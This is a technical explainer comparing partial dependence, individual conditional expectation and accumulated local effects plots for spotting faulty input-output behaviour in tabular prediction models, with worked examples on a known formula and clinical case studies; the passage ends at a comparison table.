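# Partial dependence, accumulated local effects and per-point influence plots for detecting model misbehaviour

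## What feature-effect plots are and which faults they can expose

A feature-effect plot shows how the output of a trained machine-learning model depends on one of its inputs. The horizontal axis shows the input, such as a patient's age, and the vertical axis shows the model's prediction or that input's contribution to it. People use these plots because most models now in use are too large to understand by inspecting them directly.

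The models covered here work on tabular data, meaning a table with one row per case (a patient, a loan, a house) and one column per recorded property. One column holds the outcome to predict, and the others are the model's features. Training searches for a function that takes a row's features and returns a number close to that row's outcome. In a linear model, the function is a short formula with one coefficient per feature, so a reader can see that, say, each extra year of age adds 0.3 to the score. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits, and gradient boosting (XGBoost is a widely used implementation) adds up the predictions of many small trees. A reader cannot tell from the thousands of splits in either kind of model how age affects the score.

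### What test accuracy leaves open

Models are usually checked for accuracy on test data, which was not used in training. Accuracy measures how close the predictions are to the outcomes, so models that use their features quite differently can get the same score. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Performance is not enough* with three strongly correlated features, of which only x1 and x2 affect the outcome. They fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, and adjusted the last three until all four explained 72.9% of the variance in the test data, with the same typical error. The tree uses only x1. The forest's predictions rise with all three features, including the irrelevant x3, and the network's predictions change direction as x3 grows.

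That example is engineered, so it proves only that the thing can happen. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, looked at 35 real datasets. On each they trained a batch of models, kept those with an error within 5% of the best, and drew a confidence interval around the kept models' average effect curve. In 15 of the 29 datasets for which they report a result, the best model's own curve lay inside the interval at fewer than 70% of the points. (The interval belongs to the average and narrows as more models enter it, so a curve can fall outside while differing little from the rest.)

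Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained XGBoost on 435 trial patients to predict whether bladder cancer would come back. When they changed each patient's record to the next-worse tumour stage and left everything else alone, the predicted risk fell in 74.3% of cases. When they did the same with carcinoma in situ, a high-risk form of the disease, it fell in 90.2%. They also built a second version of the model, constrained so that predicted risk could not fall as disease got worse. The two versions had almost the same AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random patient who relapsed above a random patient who did not), 0.723 with the constraint and 0.718 without it, so AUC did not reveal the fault. Calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies, did not reveal it either.

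A ranking of features by importance did not reveal the fault either, because it reports the size of each feature's contribution without its sign. The signed contributions behind the ranking did go in the wrong direction. A feature-effect plot shows this direction. With stage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical, a reader can see whether the model's predicted risk rises or falls as stage increases. Logistic regression, a linear method, had the same fault on the same data, but its negative coefficient shows the fault directly.

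### Four terms

- Two features are correlated when one helps to predict the other, as height helps to predict weight. The usual correlation coefficient picks up only straight-line relations. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, plot two highly dependent features whose coefficient is close to zero, and dependence of that sort causes the same trouble for the plots.
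- An interaction is present when the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another, as when an extra room adds more to a predicted house price in a city than in a village.
- An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, so it has no interactions: one amount for floor area plus one amount for the age of the house.
- An off-data combination is a set of feature values that is absent or very rare in the data. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a six-year-old child 193 cm tall.

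### Five faults

Misbehaviour here means that a model's output depends on its inputs in a way its owner did not expect and would not accept. A plot might expose five forms of it: a feature that the model does not use, an effect in the wrong direction, a jump or reversal over part of a feature's range, a subgroup for which the effect is reversed, and odd output for combinations of feature values that lie outside the data.

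Repairing a model can cause it to ignore a feature. When Abbas and colleagues constrained their model so that predicted risk could not fall as stage worsened, the training algorithm largely dropped stage, which fell to 17th of 18 features in importance, with carcinoma in situ last. They argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with an inverted effect. That seems right, but an owner might wrongly assume that the repaired model now raises risk with stage.

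*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recounts the best-known example of an effect in the wrong direction. A model trained on data from 14,199 patients to predict death from pneumonia gave people with asthma a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have given patients with asthma lower priority.

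Jumps and reversals are harder to catch because the overall trend can look fine. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes another pneumonia model, in which the predicted chance of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a model of ten-year survival on 68,345 men with prostate cancer. Clinicians expected survival to fall steadily as tumour stage rose, but the model's curve went up and down. The reversals on their curves appeared where data were plentiful as well as where they were sparse, so sparse data cannot be the whole explanation.

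A fault may also be concentrated in one group of rows. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) examines an organ-transplant score that uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. The paper tests 1,000 patients without cancer against a monotonicity condition, which allows the score to move in only one direction when an input changes. The score broke this condition for 12% of patients aged 40 to 59, 74% of those over 60 and 99.9% of those under 39, so a single figure for all ages would describe none of these groups well.

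Unlike the other faults, odd output on feature combinations absent from the data cannot show up in any test row, because no test row contains those combinations. More data of the same kind does not help, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves for configurations that the data source never produces. People disagree about whether a model's behaviour on such combinations matters.

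### Describing the model and describing the world

A curve that slopes in an unexpected direction may accurately reflect the model, the world, both or neither. In the bladder-cancer trial, the cancer came back more often in patients with less advanced disease: 45.1% of those at the least advanced stage (Ta), 28.4% at the next (T1) and 18.8% of those in the carcinoma in situ category. The model had therefore reproduced its data faithfully. The pattern probably reflected treatment, with sicker patients getting more of it, though Abbas and colleagues could not separate treatment from severity in their records. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, had treatment records for a similar pattern. Among intensive-care patients, the risk of death falls at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, and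 the fall coincides with greater use of a form of dialysis.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the choice as one between explanations that are true to the model and explanations that are true to the data. An applicant whom a bank has turned down needs the first kind, because she wants to know what this particular model would do if her record changed. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs the second, since many other models would have fitted the data equally well and the particular one used is of no interest. The paper covers one kind of attribution, but the distinction applies to every plot discussed here.

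People often mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used popular explanation methods and found that about 42.5% did this. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations would not make that inference safe. Accuracy compares predictions with outcomes, and an explanation is computed from the model alone, so neither provides evidence about the mechanism that produced the outcomes. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment.

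This matters less for detecting misbehaviour, which requires only a correct description of the model. The model's owner supplies the expectation to compare that description with. Apley and Zhu (2016) observe in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that if predicted cardiac risk falls with age, either the model is unreliable or someone has discovered a surprising new phenomenon. The plot cannot show which is true, but it is still useful because it reveals the unexpected trend.

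### A model with known coefficients

To judge a plot one needs a model whose behaviour is known beforehand. The running example comes from Grömping:

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.1 x1 x2

Both features are normally distributed. Feature x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Their correlation is −0.9, so rows with a high x1 nearly always have a low x2. The last term is an interaction, so the effect of x2 depends on x1. Raising x2 by one unit changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1 x1, which is +0.5 at the average x1 and +0.9 at x1 = 14. The change is negative only where x1 is below 5, in about 0.6% of rows. Feature x1 has a much stronger effect, and raising it by one unit at the average x2 adds 6 to the prediction.

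Off-data combinations are easy to find here. For example, x1 = 14 and x2 = 60 are each two standard deviations above their means, which is unremarkable for either feature alone. But rows with x1 = 14 have an x2 of about 41, give or take 2.2, so x2 is practically never 60 in those rows. The formula still returns 268 for this pair, which is correct because the formula defines the true values in this example.

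A flexible model fitted to data has no such guarantee. Grömping simulated 2,000 rows from the formula, added a little noise, and trained two random forests that differed in one setting. Both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. On a grid covering the full range of both features, including the corners with no data, the forests had mean squared errors of 336 and 133, compared with 0.044 for a linear model of the correct form.

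### Why the obvious plot misleads

The obvious way to plot the effect of x2 is to average the predictions for rows with x2 near some value, then repeat for other values. Apley and Zhu call the result a marginal plot. It gives the following on the running example.

| x2 | Average x1 among rows with this x2 | Marginal plot | Prediction with x1 held at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11.8 | 242.4 | 232.5 |
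| 50 | 10.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| 55 | 8.2 | 225.8 | 237.5 |

The marginal plot drops by 16.6 over a range where raising x2 in an average row lifts the prediction by 5. Rows with a higher x2 also have a lower x1, as the second column shows, and the plot attributes the effect of the lower x1 to x2. At x2 = 50, each extra unit of x2 adds 0.5 to the prediction but comes with 0.36 less of x1, and each unit of x1 adds 6. The plot's slope there is therefore exactly 0.5 − 0.36 × 6 = −1.66. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, the error of regressing an outcome on one variable while leaving out another that moves with it.

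The slope therefore depends on both the data and the model. With the same formula, it would be +0.5 if the features were uncorrelated and +2.66 if their correlation were +0.9. The marginal plot can slope even when the model does not use the feature. If the formula were 6 x1, the plot of x2 would still slope down by 2.16 per unit, an instance of the failure that Molnar and colleagues warn about. An owner checking for faults would get a false alarm about the direction of the effect in the running example, and would not notice that the model ignores x2 in the simpler one. The plot does correctly show which predictions go with which values of x2 in the population, which is sometimes worth knowing, but Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation to use it for reading effects.

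### Three families of plot

Three kinds of plot are meant to isolate the feature's own effect. Partial dependence (PD), which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, sets the feature to a given value in every row and averages the predictions. In 2015, Goldstein and colleagues added the individual curves behind that average. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu proposed to avoid PD's reliance on combinations of feature values unlike those in the data, averages small prediction changes among rows near each value and adds up the averages. Per-point influence plots, also known as SHAP dependence plots or influence sensitivity plots, use one dot per row to show the share of the prediction attributed to the feature. This share is usually calculated as a Shapley value, using a rule for dividing gains that Lloyd Shapley devised for game theory in 1953. Datta and colleagues (2016) and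 Lundberg and Lee (2017), among others, adapted the rule to machine learning.

Apley and Zhu show that, for an additive model, PD and ALE both recover a feature's true effect up to a vertical shift, however strongly the features are correlated. The model in the running example has a product term, so it is not additive, and its PD and ALE curves differ.

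## The case for partial dependence

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced partial dependence together with gradient boosting, as a way to interpret boosted models. Partial dependence requires only a model's predictions, so it works as well on a neural network as on a linear formula.

### Definition and algorithm

Let v be a value of the plotted feature and c the values of all the other features in a row, so that the model's prediction is f(v, c). Partial dependence at v is the expected prediction with the plotted feature fixed at v and the other features drawn at random from the population:

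PD(v) = E[f(v, C)] = ∫ f(v, c) p(c) dc

Here p(c) is the distribution of the other features over the whole population, and it stays the same for every v. The marginal plot instead uses p(c | v), the distribution of those features among rows that actually have the value v. Friedman considered this alternative and rejected it.

In practice the n rows of a dataset stand in for p(c):

PD(v) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(v, cᵢ)

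where cᵢ holds the other features of row i. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, sets out the calculation as a short loop:

1. Choose k values of the feature at which to draw the curve.
2. Copy the dataset and overwrite the feature with the first of these values in every row.
3. Run the model on the copy and average the n predictions.
4. Do the same for the remaining values, then plot the k averages.

Three rows from the running example are enough to show the loop at work. Each has the x2 that is typical for its x1.

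| Row | Prediction with x2 set to 45 | x2 set to 50 | x2 set to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 6, x2 = 59 | 210.5 | 211.0 | 211.5 |
| x1 = 10, x2 = 50 | 232.5 | 235.0 | 237.5 |
| x1 = 14, x2 = 41 | 254.5 | 259.0 | 263.5 |
| Average (PD) | 232.5 | 235.0 | 237.5 |

For the whole population, replace x1 in the formula by its mean of 10:

PD(x2) = 200 + 10 − 0.5 x2 + 0.1 × 10 × x2 = 210 + 0.5 x2

The calculation uses only the mean of x1, so the correlation between the features does not affect the result. Grömping shows that the partial dependence line is the same for correlations of −0.9, 0 and +0.9, while the marginal plot differs each time. The same calculation for x1 gives PD(x1) = 175 + 6 x1.

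The drawback of this stability appears in the bottom right of the table, where the 263.5 comes from a row with x1 = 14 and x2 = 55. That combination practically never occurs, and critics object to PD's use of such combinations.

### What the curve costs

The loop needs k × n predictions for each feature, where k is the number of grid values and n is the number of rows. With 2,000 rows and 20 values, that is 40,000 predictions. A plot of two features together on a 20 by 20 grid needs 800,000. In Greenwell's example, a dataset of Boston house prices, the average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values. Using all of them would require 446 passes over the data, so he recommends a coarser grid, which gives much the same curve.

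The choice of grid only determines where the curve is evaluated, so adding or removing a point doesn't change the curve's values at the other points. A coarse grid can still miss a narrow dip or put a jump in the wrong place, and an owner looking for faults would want to see both features.

Friedman offered a faster method for decision trees that doesn't require a pass through the data. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that v belongs to. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the fraction of training rows that went that way. The estimate of PD(v) is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

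This shortcut is approximate, and its weights depend on the correlation between features. Suppose a tree for the running example splits first on x2 at 50 and then on x1 at 10. For v = 55, the method takes the branch with x2 above 50, where about 86% of the training rows have x1 below 10, and uses that share as the weight for x1 below 10. The definition of PD uses 50%, the share in the whole dataset.

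In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove that Shapley values relying on the same approximation can differ between two trees with identical predictions, and that more data need not remove the error. They also compared the approximation with an exact calculation on 96 benchmark datasets. In 33 of them, the two methods' importance scores for some of the leading main effects and interactions differed by more than 30%.

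Users may not know which version they have. According to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, part of the user guide to the popular Python library scikit-learn, the library applies the shortcut by default to the tree models that support it, and the two methods will probably disagree when features are correlated. For a tree model with correlated features, the full calculation is the safer choice.

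There is now little reason to accept the approximation for the sake of speed. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, gives exact results for tree models in time proportional to the number of rows. On a model of 20 trees with seven features and 8,000 rows, it computed PD for every feature subset in 1.26 seconds, while the slowest method in their comparison took 13,722 seconds. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, report a further speed-up of about six times on large datasets. On 400,000 rows, their method runs up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn's.

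Fast algorithms for computing partial dependence (PD) in tree models make it practical to do without a grid. A tree model's predictions can change only at the thresholds where its trees split, so evaluating PD once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the complete curve, with every jump in the right place. Neural networks and other models without this structure still need the loop over grid values.

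### Individual curves

Each row of the table above, read from left to right, is already a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing these curves instead of only their average. The individual curve of row i is f(v, cᵢ), the prediction for that row as the plotted feature varies and everything else about the row stays fixed. PD is the mean of the n individual curves, by its definition. The curves cost nothing extra, since the loop computes them anyway. (Friedman's tree shortcut does not produce them.)

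Friedman had suggested something similar in 2001, drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows to check how far they stray from the average. Goldstein and colleagues made the curves a plot of their own, with a dot on each curve at the row's actual value. The dots show how far a stretch of curve lies from the real data.

In the running example, the curve for x2 of a row with a given x1 is

(200 + x1) + (−0.5 + 0.1 x1) x2

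This is a straight line whose slope depends on x1. The slopes average 0.5, which is the slope of the PD line, and about 95% of them lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The PD line alone does not show this variation, and in other models it can hide subgroups whose effects cancel.

Individual curves can be hard to compare when they start at different heights. At x2 = 45 the three rows in the table are already 44 apart, which makes a difference in slope easy to overlook. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also define centred curves. They pick a reference value v*, usually the lowest or highest in the data, and subtract each row's prediction at that value:

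f(v, cᵢ) − f(v*, cᵢ)

All three lines start at zero at the reference value, x2 = 45. At x2 = 55 they reach 1, 5 and 9, and their average, 5, is the rise in PD.

Centring also gives a test for interactions. If the plotted feature has none, the model is a sum g(v) + h(c), every individual curve is a copy of g shifted up or down, and the centred curves all coincide. Curves that fan out or cross reveal an interaction, and colouring them by the value of a second feature may show whether that feature is involved. Goldstein and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated rows in which the outcome was X1² + X2 plus noise, using a model that could include an interaction between the two features. The curves for X1 were near-parallel parabolas, so the model had learned almost no interaction. PD could not have shown this, because parallel and non-parallel curves can have the same average.

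When the centred curves coincide, it does not matter which rows one averages. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that, without interactions, the choice of rows adds no sampling error to the centred PD curve.

### When PD recovers the right shape

Friedman justified PD by two cases in which it gives a complete description of what a feature does. In the first, the model is a sum of a part that depends on the plotted feature and a part that depends on the rest, f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c). Then

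PD(v) = (1/n) Σ [g(v) + h(cᵢ)] = g(v) + (1/n) Σ h(cᵢ)

The last term does not contain v, so PD equals g up to a constant. In the second case the model is a product, f(v, c) = g(v) × h(c), and

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ g(v) h(cᵢ) = g(v) × (1/n) Σ h(cᵢ)

so PD equals g up to a factor. (If h averages to zero the factor is zero, and PD is flat however strong the effect.)

Neither proof uses the joint distribution of the features, so both hold however the features are correlated. They fail for the marginal plot because the average of h changes along the curve.

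The running example looks like neither case, but a little algebra turns it into a constant plus a product:

f = 205 + 0.1 (x1 − 5)(x2 + 10)

The second proof still holds when a constant is added, so PD has the correct shape here too. The average of x1 − 5 is 5, which makes the PD 205 + 0.5 (x2 + 10), or 210 + 0.5 x2, as found earlier. The effect of x2 changes direction at x1 = 5 because the factor x1 − 5 changes sign there.

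Most trained models are neither a sum nor a product of a function of the feature and a function of the other features. For these models, Friedman claims only that PD describes the feature's influence more completely the closer the model is to one of those two forms. He suggests testing how close it is by computing PD for the feature and for all the other features jointly, then checking how well the sum or product of the two reproduces the model's predictions.

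Friedman recommends plotting two features together when they interact strongly. He did this with a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemistry. The joint plot showed that the prediction barely depended on either gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and depended more on each as the other increased.

### The argument for using it

The main strength of PD may be that it is easy to explain. The height of the curve at v is the average prediction the model would make if every row had the value v for that feature. A doctor or a loan officer can understand that definition and say beforehand what the curve should look like. Friedman used his own plots this way when he modelled the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from questionnaire answers. He reported that the curves contained no apparent surprises and mostly confirmed prior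 suspicions. For instance, predicted income peaked at ages 45 to 54. That model was additive, so each curve completely described its feature's contribution.

The height of a PD curve is meaningful and is in the units of the prediction. Grömping points out that only the changes in an ALE curve are meaningful, not its level. PD also doesn't require dividing the data into bins, so users can't choose a bad bin width.

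PD is also an experiment on the model, in which the user changes one input, leaves the others alone and records the output. Causal claims about the world usually fail because of hidden common causes of the feature and the outcome. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box”* (Zhao, 2024) points out that this problem doesn't arise when the outcome is the model's own prediction, because the prediction is computed only from the features. This is a strong point in PD's favour for an owner who wants to know how a model responds to an input. However, PD covers a change to that input alone, so if raising the feature in reality would also raise others, PD leaves out their contribution.

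*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on how far PD can move when the data change and the model does not. If predictions never exceed B in size, PD at any point changes by at most 2B times the distance between the old and new distributions of the *other* features. If the plotted feature becomes more strongly correlated with the others while the distribution of those others stays the same, that distance is zero and PD cannot change. The corresponding limit for the marginal plot depends on the distribution of the other features at each v, which does change.

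PD still depends on the data it averages over. In the running example, the same model's PD line for x2 would fall by 0.1 per unit in a population where x1 averaged 4 instead of 10. Grömping therefore treats the choice of rows as a separate decision. The rows need not be the training data, and she advises asking which population the model will be used on and whether its predictions are valid there.

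Grömping compares PD, ALE and marginal plots and concludes that PD is "the only conceptually convincing" one. PD and ALE agree on additive models, but when correlated features interact, the ALE curve for a single feature also reflects the correlation and part of the interaction. In the running example, the prediction for every row is linear in x2, and so is the PD curve, but the ALE curve bends. Grömping regards this as the same sort of defect that led everyone to reject the marginal plot.

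That argument is convincing for a model that is right everywhere, which is the case she considers. She is less confident about models fitted to strongly correlated data. One of her two random forests had an almost flat PD curve where the true line rises by 0.5 per unit, because its predictions were poor in the empty corners of the data. She still recommends PD over ALE, provided that users plot the individual curves and the actual predictions with it. For strongly correlated features, she suggests splitting the rows into groups by the correlated feature and drawing a separate PD curve for each group, covering only the range of values found in that group.

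### Reading PD as cause and effect

Some users also want PD to tell them about the world, such as how much house prices would rise if a city cut its air pollution. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that Friedman's formula is the same as back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. Pearl's formula averages the expected outcome, given v and c, over p(c). A good predictive model estimates that expected outcome, and PD does the averaging.

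The formula gives the causal effect if none of the other features is a consequence of the plotted one and if together they block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for all common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome. Establishing both conditions requires knowledge of the subject, since the data alone are usually not enough. Zhao also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of v and c has some chance of occurring, and the running example barely meets this requirement.

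Zhao and Hastie apply this to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution causes none of the other recorded attributes, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these attributes include the common causes of pollution and prices. Their PD curves suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. They leave open whether pollution or something unrecorded causes the drop.

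Distance from the city's employment centres violates the first condition, because location affects crime and much else in the data. House prices rise with distance in the raw data, but the individual curves from a random forest fall, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie interpret the fall as the direct effect of distance with crime and the other variables held fixed, meaning that people pay more for the closer of two otherwise identical areas. Someone who read the PD curve as the full effect of moving further out would get the direction wrong.

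The causal reading also depends on the model being close to the truth. When Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of cars, the PD curves for acceleration showed different trends. Each curve may describe its own model correctly, but they cannot all show how acceleration affects fuel economy.

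## The case for accumulated local effects

Partial dependence uses combinations of feature values outside the data because it moves every row to every value of the plotted feature. Apley and Zhu designed accumulated local effects (ALE) to move each row only a short way from its own value. ALE is now a common recommendation for correlated features, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, presents it as the robust alternative to partial dependence for them.

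### Definition and estimate

With v, c and f(v, c) as in the definition of PD, a smooth model has a partial derivative f′(v, c), the rate at which the prediction changes as the plotted feature rises and the others stay fixed. ALE averages this rate over the rows that have a given value z, then adds up the averages from v₀, the bottom of the feature's range, to v:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[f′(z, C) | plotted feature = z] dz − constant, with z running from v₀ to v

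The constant makes the curve average zero over the data. Like the marginal plot, ALE takes the expectation over p(c | z), whereas PD uses p(c).

In practice, differences between predictions take the place of the derivative, so the method also works for tree models:

1. Cut the feature's range into K bins at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in a bin, predict with the feature set to the bin's upper edge, predict again with it set to the lower edge, and subtract.
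3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the rows.

With zₖ for the upper edge of bin k and nₖ for its number of rows, the height at the upper edge of bin m before the final shift is

Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)]

where k runs from 1 to m and i runs over the rows in bin k.

The table below applies this to ten invented rows, two in each of five bins, that follow the pattern of the running example. The last two columns give the height of the curve at each bin's upper edge.

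| Bin of x2 | x1 of the two rows | Change in each prediction | Average | Running total | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | 13, 12 | 4.8, 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −2.8 |
| 46 to 49 | 12, 10 | 2.1, 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 | −1.0 |
| 49 to 51 | 11, 9 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| 51 to 54 | 10, 8 | 1.5, 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 54 to 60 | 8, 7 | 1.8, 1.2 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

For the row with x1 = 13, the model predicts 249.8 at x2 = 46 and 245.0 at x2 = 40, which gives the 4.8 in the first line. Each row's x2 value stays within its bin. The average change per unit of x2 falls from 0.75 in the first bin to 0.25 in the last, so the curve flattens towards the right. Real plots use many more bins (Apley and Zhu used 100 for a dataset of bike rentals), and the number of bins affects how noisy the curve is.

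### Why differences avoid the marginal plot's error

Like ALE, the marginal plot uses only rows near each value of x2, but it averages the predictions themselves, so its curve reflects changes in x1 as well as x2. ALE averages differences between two predictions for the same row. Since x1 is the same in both, any part of the prediction that depends on x1 alone cancels. If the formula were 6 x1, every difference would be zero and the ALE curve for x2 would be flat, correctly showing that x2 has no effect. Apley and Zhu compare this to paired differences, as when a trial measures the same patients before and after treatment.

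For an additive model, f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c), the cancellation is complete:

f(zₖ, c) − f(zₖ₋₁, c) = g(zₖ) − g(zₖ₋₁)

Adding up these differences gives g(v) − g(v₀) at each bin edge. ALE therefore recovers g up to a vertical shift, however strongly the features are correlated and whichever rows fall in each bin. For a product, f(v, c) = g(v) × h(c), ALE is guaranteed to recover the shape of g only if the plotted feature is independent of the others. PD does not require this independence.

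ALE can also show two features together, using rectangular cells instead of bins. For each row in a cell, the method computes how much the prediction changes when the first feature moves from one edge of the cell to the other, with the second feature held at its upper edge. It then subtracts the same change computed with the second feature at its lower edge. Adding up these differences and removing each feature's separate effect leaves only the interaction.

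Two-feature ALE plots are easy to misread because they leave out the effects of each feature on its own. In Apley and Zhu's model of bike rentals, the plot for hour and weather rises around midnight as the weather gets worse, which looks like a fault. When the two single-feature curves are added, predicted rentals fall with worse weather at every hour. A model owner checking the direction of an effect should use the version that includes those curves.

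### What it costs

ALE needs two predictions per row, however many bins there are. With 2,000 rows, that is 4,000 predictions, a tenth of what PD needs on a grid of 20 values. For two features, ALE needs four predictions per row, a hundredth of what PD needs on a 20 by 20 grid.

Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop, using a neural network trained on 17,393 hours of bike rentals and 100 bins or grid values per feature. Each ALE plot took less than a second. PD took about 5 seconds for one feature and about 8 minutes for two. For tree models, exact algorithms such as FastPD have since removed much of ALE's speed advantage, but it remains for neural networks and other models where PD needs the full loop over rows and grid values.

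### A bend that no row has

In the running example, raising x2 by one unit changes a row's prediction by −0.5 + 0.1 x1. Among rows with a given x2, the average x1 is 10 − 0.36 (x2 − 50), or 28 − 0.36 x2. The slope of the ALE curve is therefore

−0.5 + 0.1 (28 − 0.36 x2) = 2.3 − 0.036 x2

and adding up the slopes gives

ALE(x2) = constant + 2.3 x2 − 0.018 x2²

The slope of the ALE curve is 0.86 at x2 = 40, 0.5 at x2 = 50 and 0.14 at x2 = 60. Yet every individual curve is a straight line, and PD is a straight line with a slope of 0.5. The ALE curve bends because ALE computes its left and right ends from different rows. Rows with a low x2 tend to have a high x1, and hence a steeper line than rows with a high x2. With a correlation of +0.9 the curve would bend the other way, and with uncorrelated features it would be the same straight line as PD.

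Grömping, who derived this result, calls ALE plots defective because of it. Someone looking at the curve would conclude that the model's response to x2 levels off, which is not true of any row. The correlation in the data affects the curve through the interaction. She bases her comparison with the marginal plot partly on the formulas. The marginal plot is 228 + 1.94 x2 − 0.036 x2², and its squared term is exactly twice that of ALE.

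Apley and Zhu had already defended this behaviour, using the model f = x1 x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. PD is flat at zero for both features, while the ALE curve for x1 is a parabola, ½ρ(x1² − 1). Raising x1 by one unit changes the prediction by x2. If ρ is large and positive, x2 usually has the same sign as x1, so predictions for real rows tend to fall as x1 increases towards zero and rise after that. The ALE curve shows this pattern, which PD misses. They still regard the debate as largely academic, because nobody should interpret a single-feature plot by itself when there is a strong interaction.

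Grömping rejects the defence because the same reasoning would excuse the marginal plot. That seems too harsh. Unlike ALE, the marginal plot can slope for a feature that the model ignores. The slope of the ALE curve at each point is also correct on average for the rows there. Rows with x2 = 40, for example, do gain an average of 0.86 from one more unit of x2. The mistake is to read the bend as the response of a single row.

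PD can also have a shape that no individual row's curve has. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, give an example in which x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 always equals x1. Their model predicts 1 − x1 − x2 when the two features add up to at most 1, and zero otherwise. Each row's curve falls in a straight line and then stays flat. PD is the smooth curve (1 − x1)²/2, which still slopes down at x1 = 0.75, although no row with that value responds to a small change in x1. The ALE curve falls with a slope of −1 until x1 = 0.5 and then stays flat, which matches how the model responds at the actual rows. An owner looking for the point where the model stops responding to x1 would find it only on the ALE plot.

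Grömping also found a use for the ALE calculation that she doesn't object to. Shuffling the x2 column first removes its correlation with x1, so every bin contains the same mix of x1 values apart from sampling error, and the resulting curve approximates PD with only as much computation as ALE. Comparing the curves before and after shuffling could help an owner investigate a bend. If shuffling straightens the bend, the model probably has an interaction. With a fitted model, the bend may also straighten because shuffling brings back the off-data combinations, where the model may behave differently.

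### Reading the curve from one end to the other

Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the change in one row's prediction as the feature moves across its whole range with the other features fixed. When features are strongly correlated, such a move would take the row far outside the data, where nobody knows whether the model's predictions are accurate. They give the same warning for additive models and PD plots. In their view, each step of the curve describes the rows in its own bin, and joining the steps just makes the overall effect easier to see. In his textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, Christoph Molnar similarly advises against interpreting the effect across intervals when features are strongly correlated, because each interval uses different rows.

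Lee's *Influence Sensitivity Plots Explained* leaves out the condition about correlation and states that ALE plots "cannot be reliably interpreted across multiple intervals". The article comes from TruEra, a company whose software draws the competing per-point influence plots.

As a general claim about what the curve says of the model, this is wrong. For an additive model, the difference in height between any two bin edges is exactly the change in every row's prediction. If the plotted feature is independent of the others, ALE equals PD up to a vertical shift, and the difference in height is the average change over all rows. The claim does hold when features are both correlated and interacting, as in the running example:

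| Change in prediction as x2 rises | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row typical of x2 = 40 (x1 = 13.6) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Row typical of x2 = 50 (x1 = 10) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Row typical of x2 = 60 (x1 = 6.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| ALE curve | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

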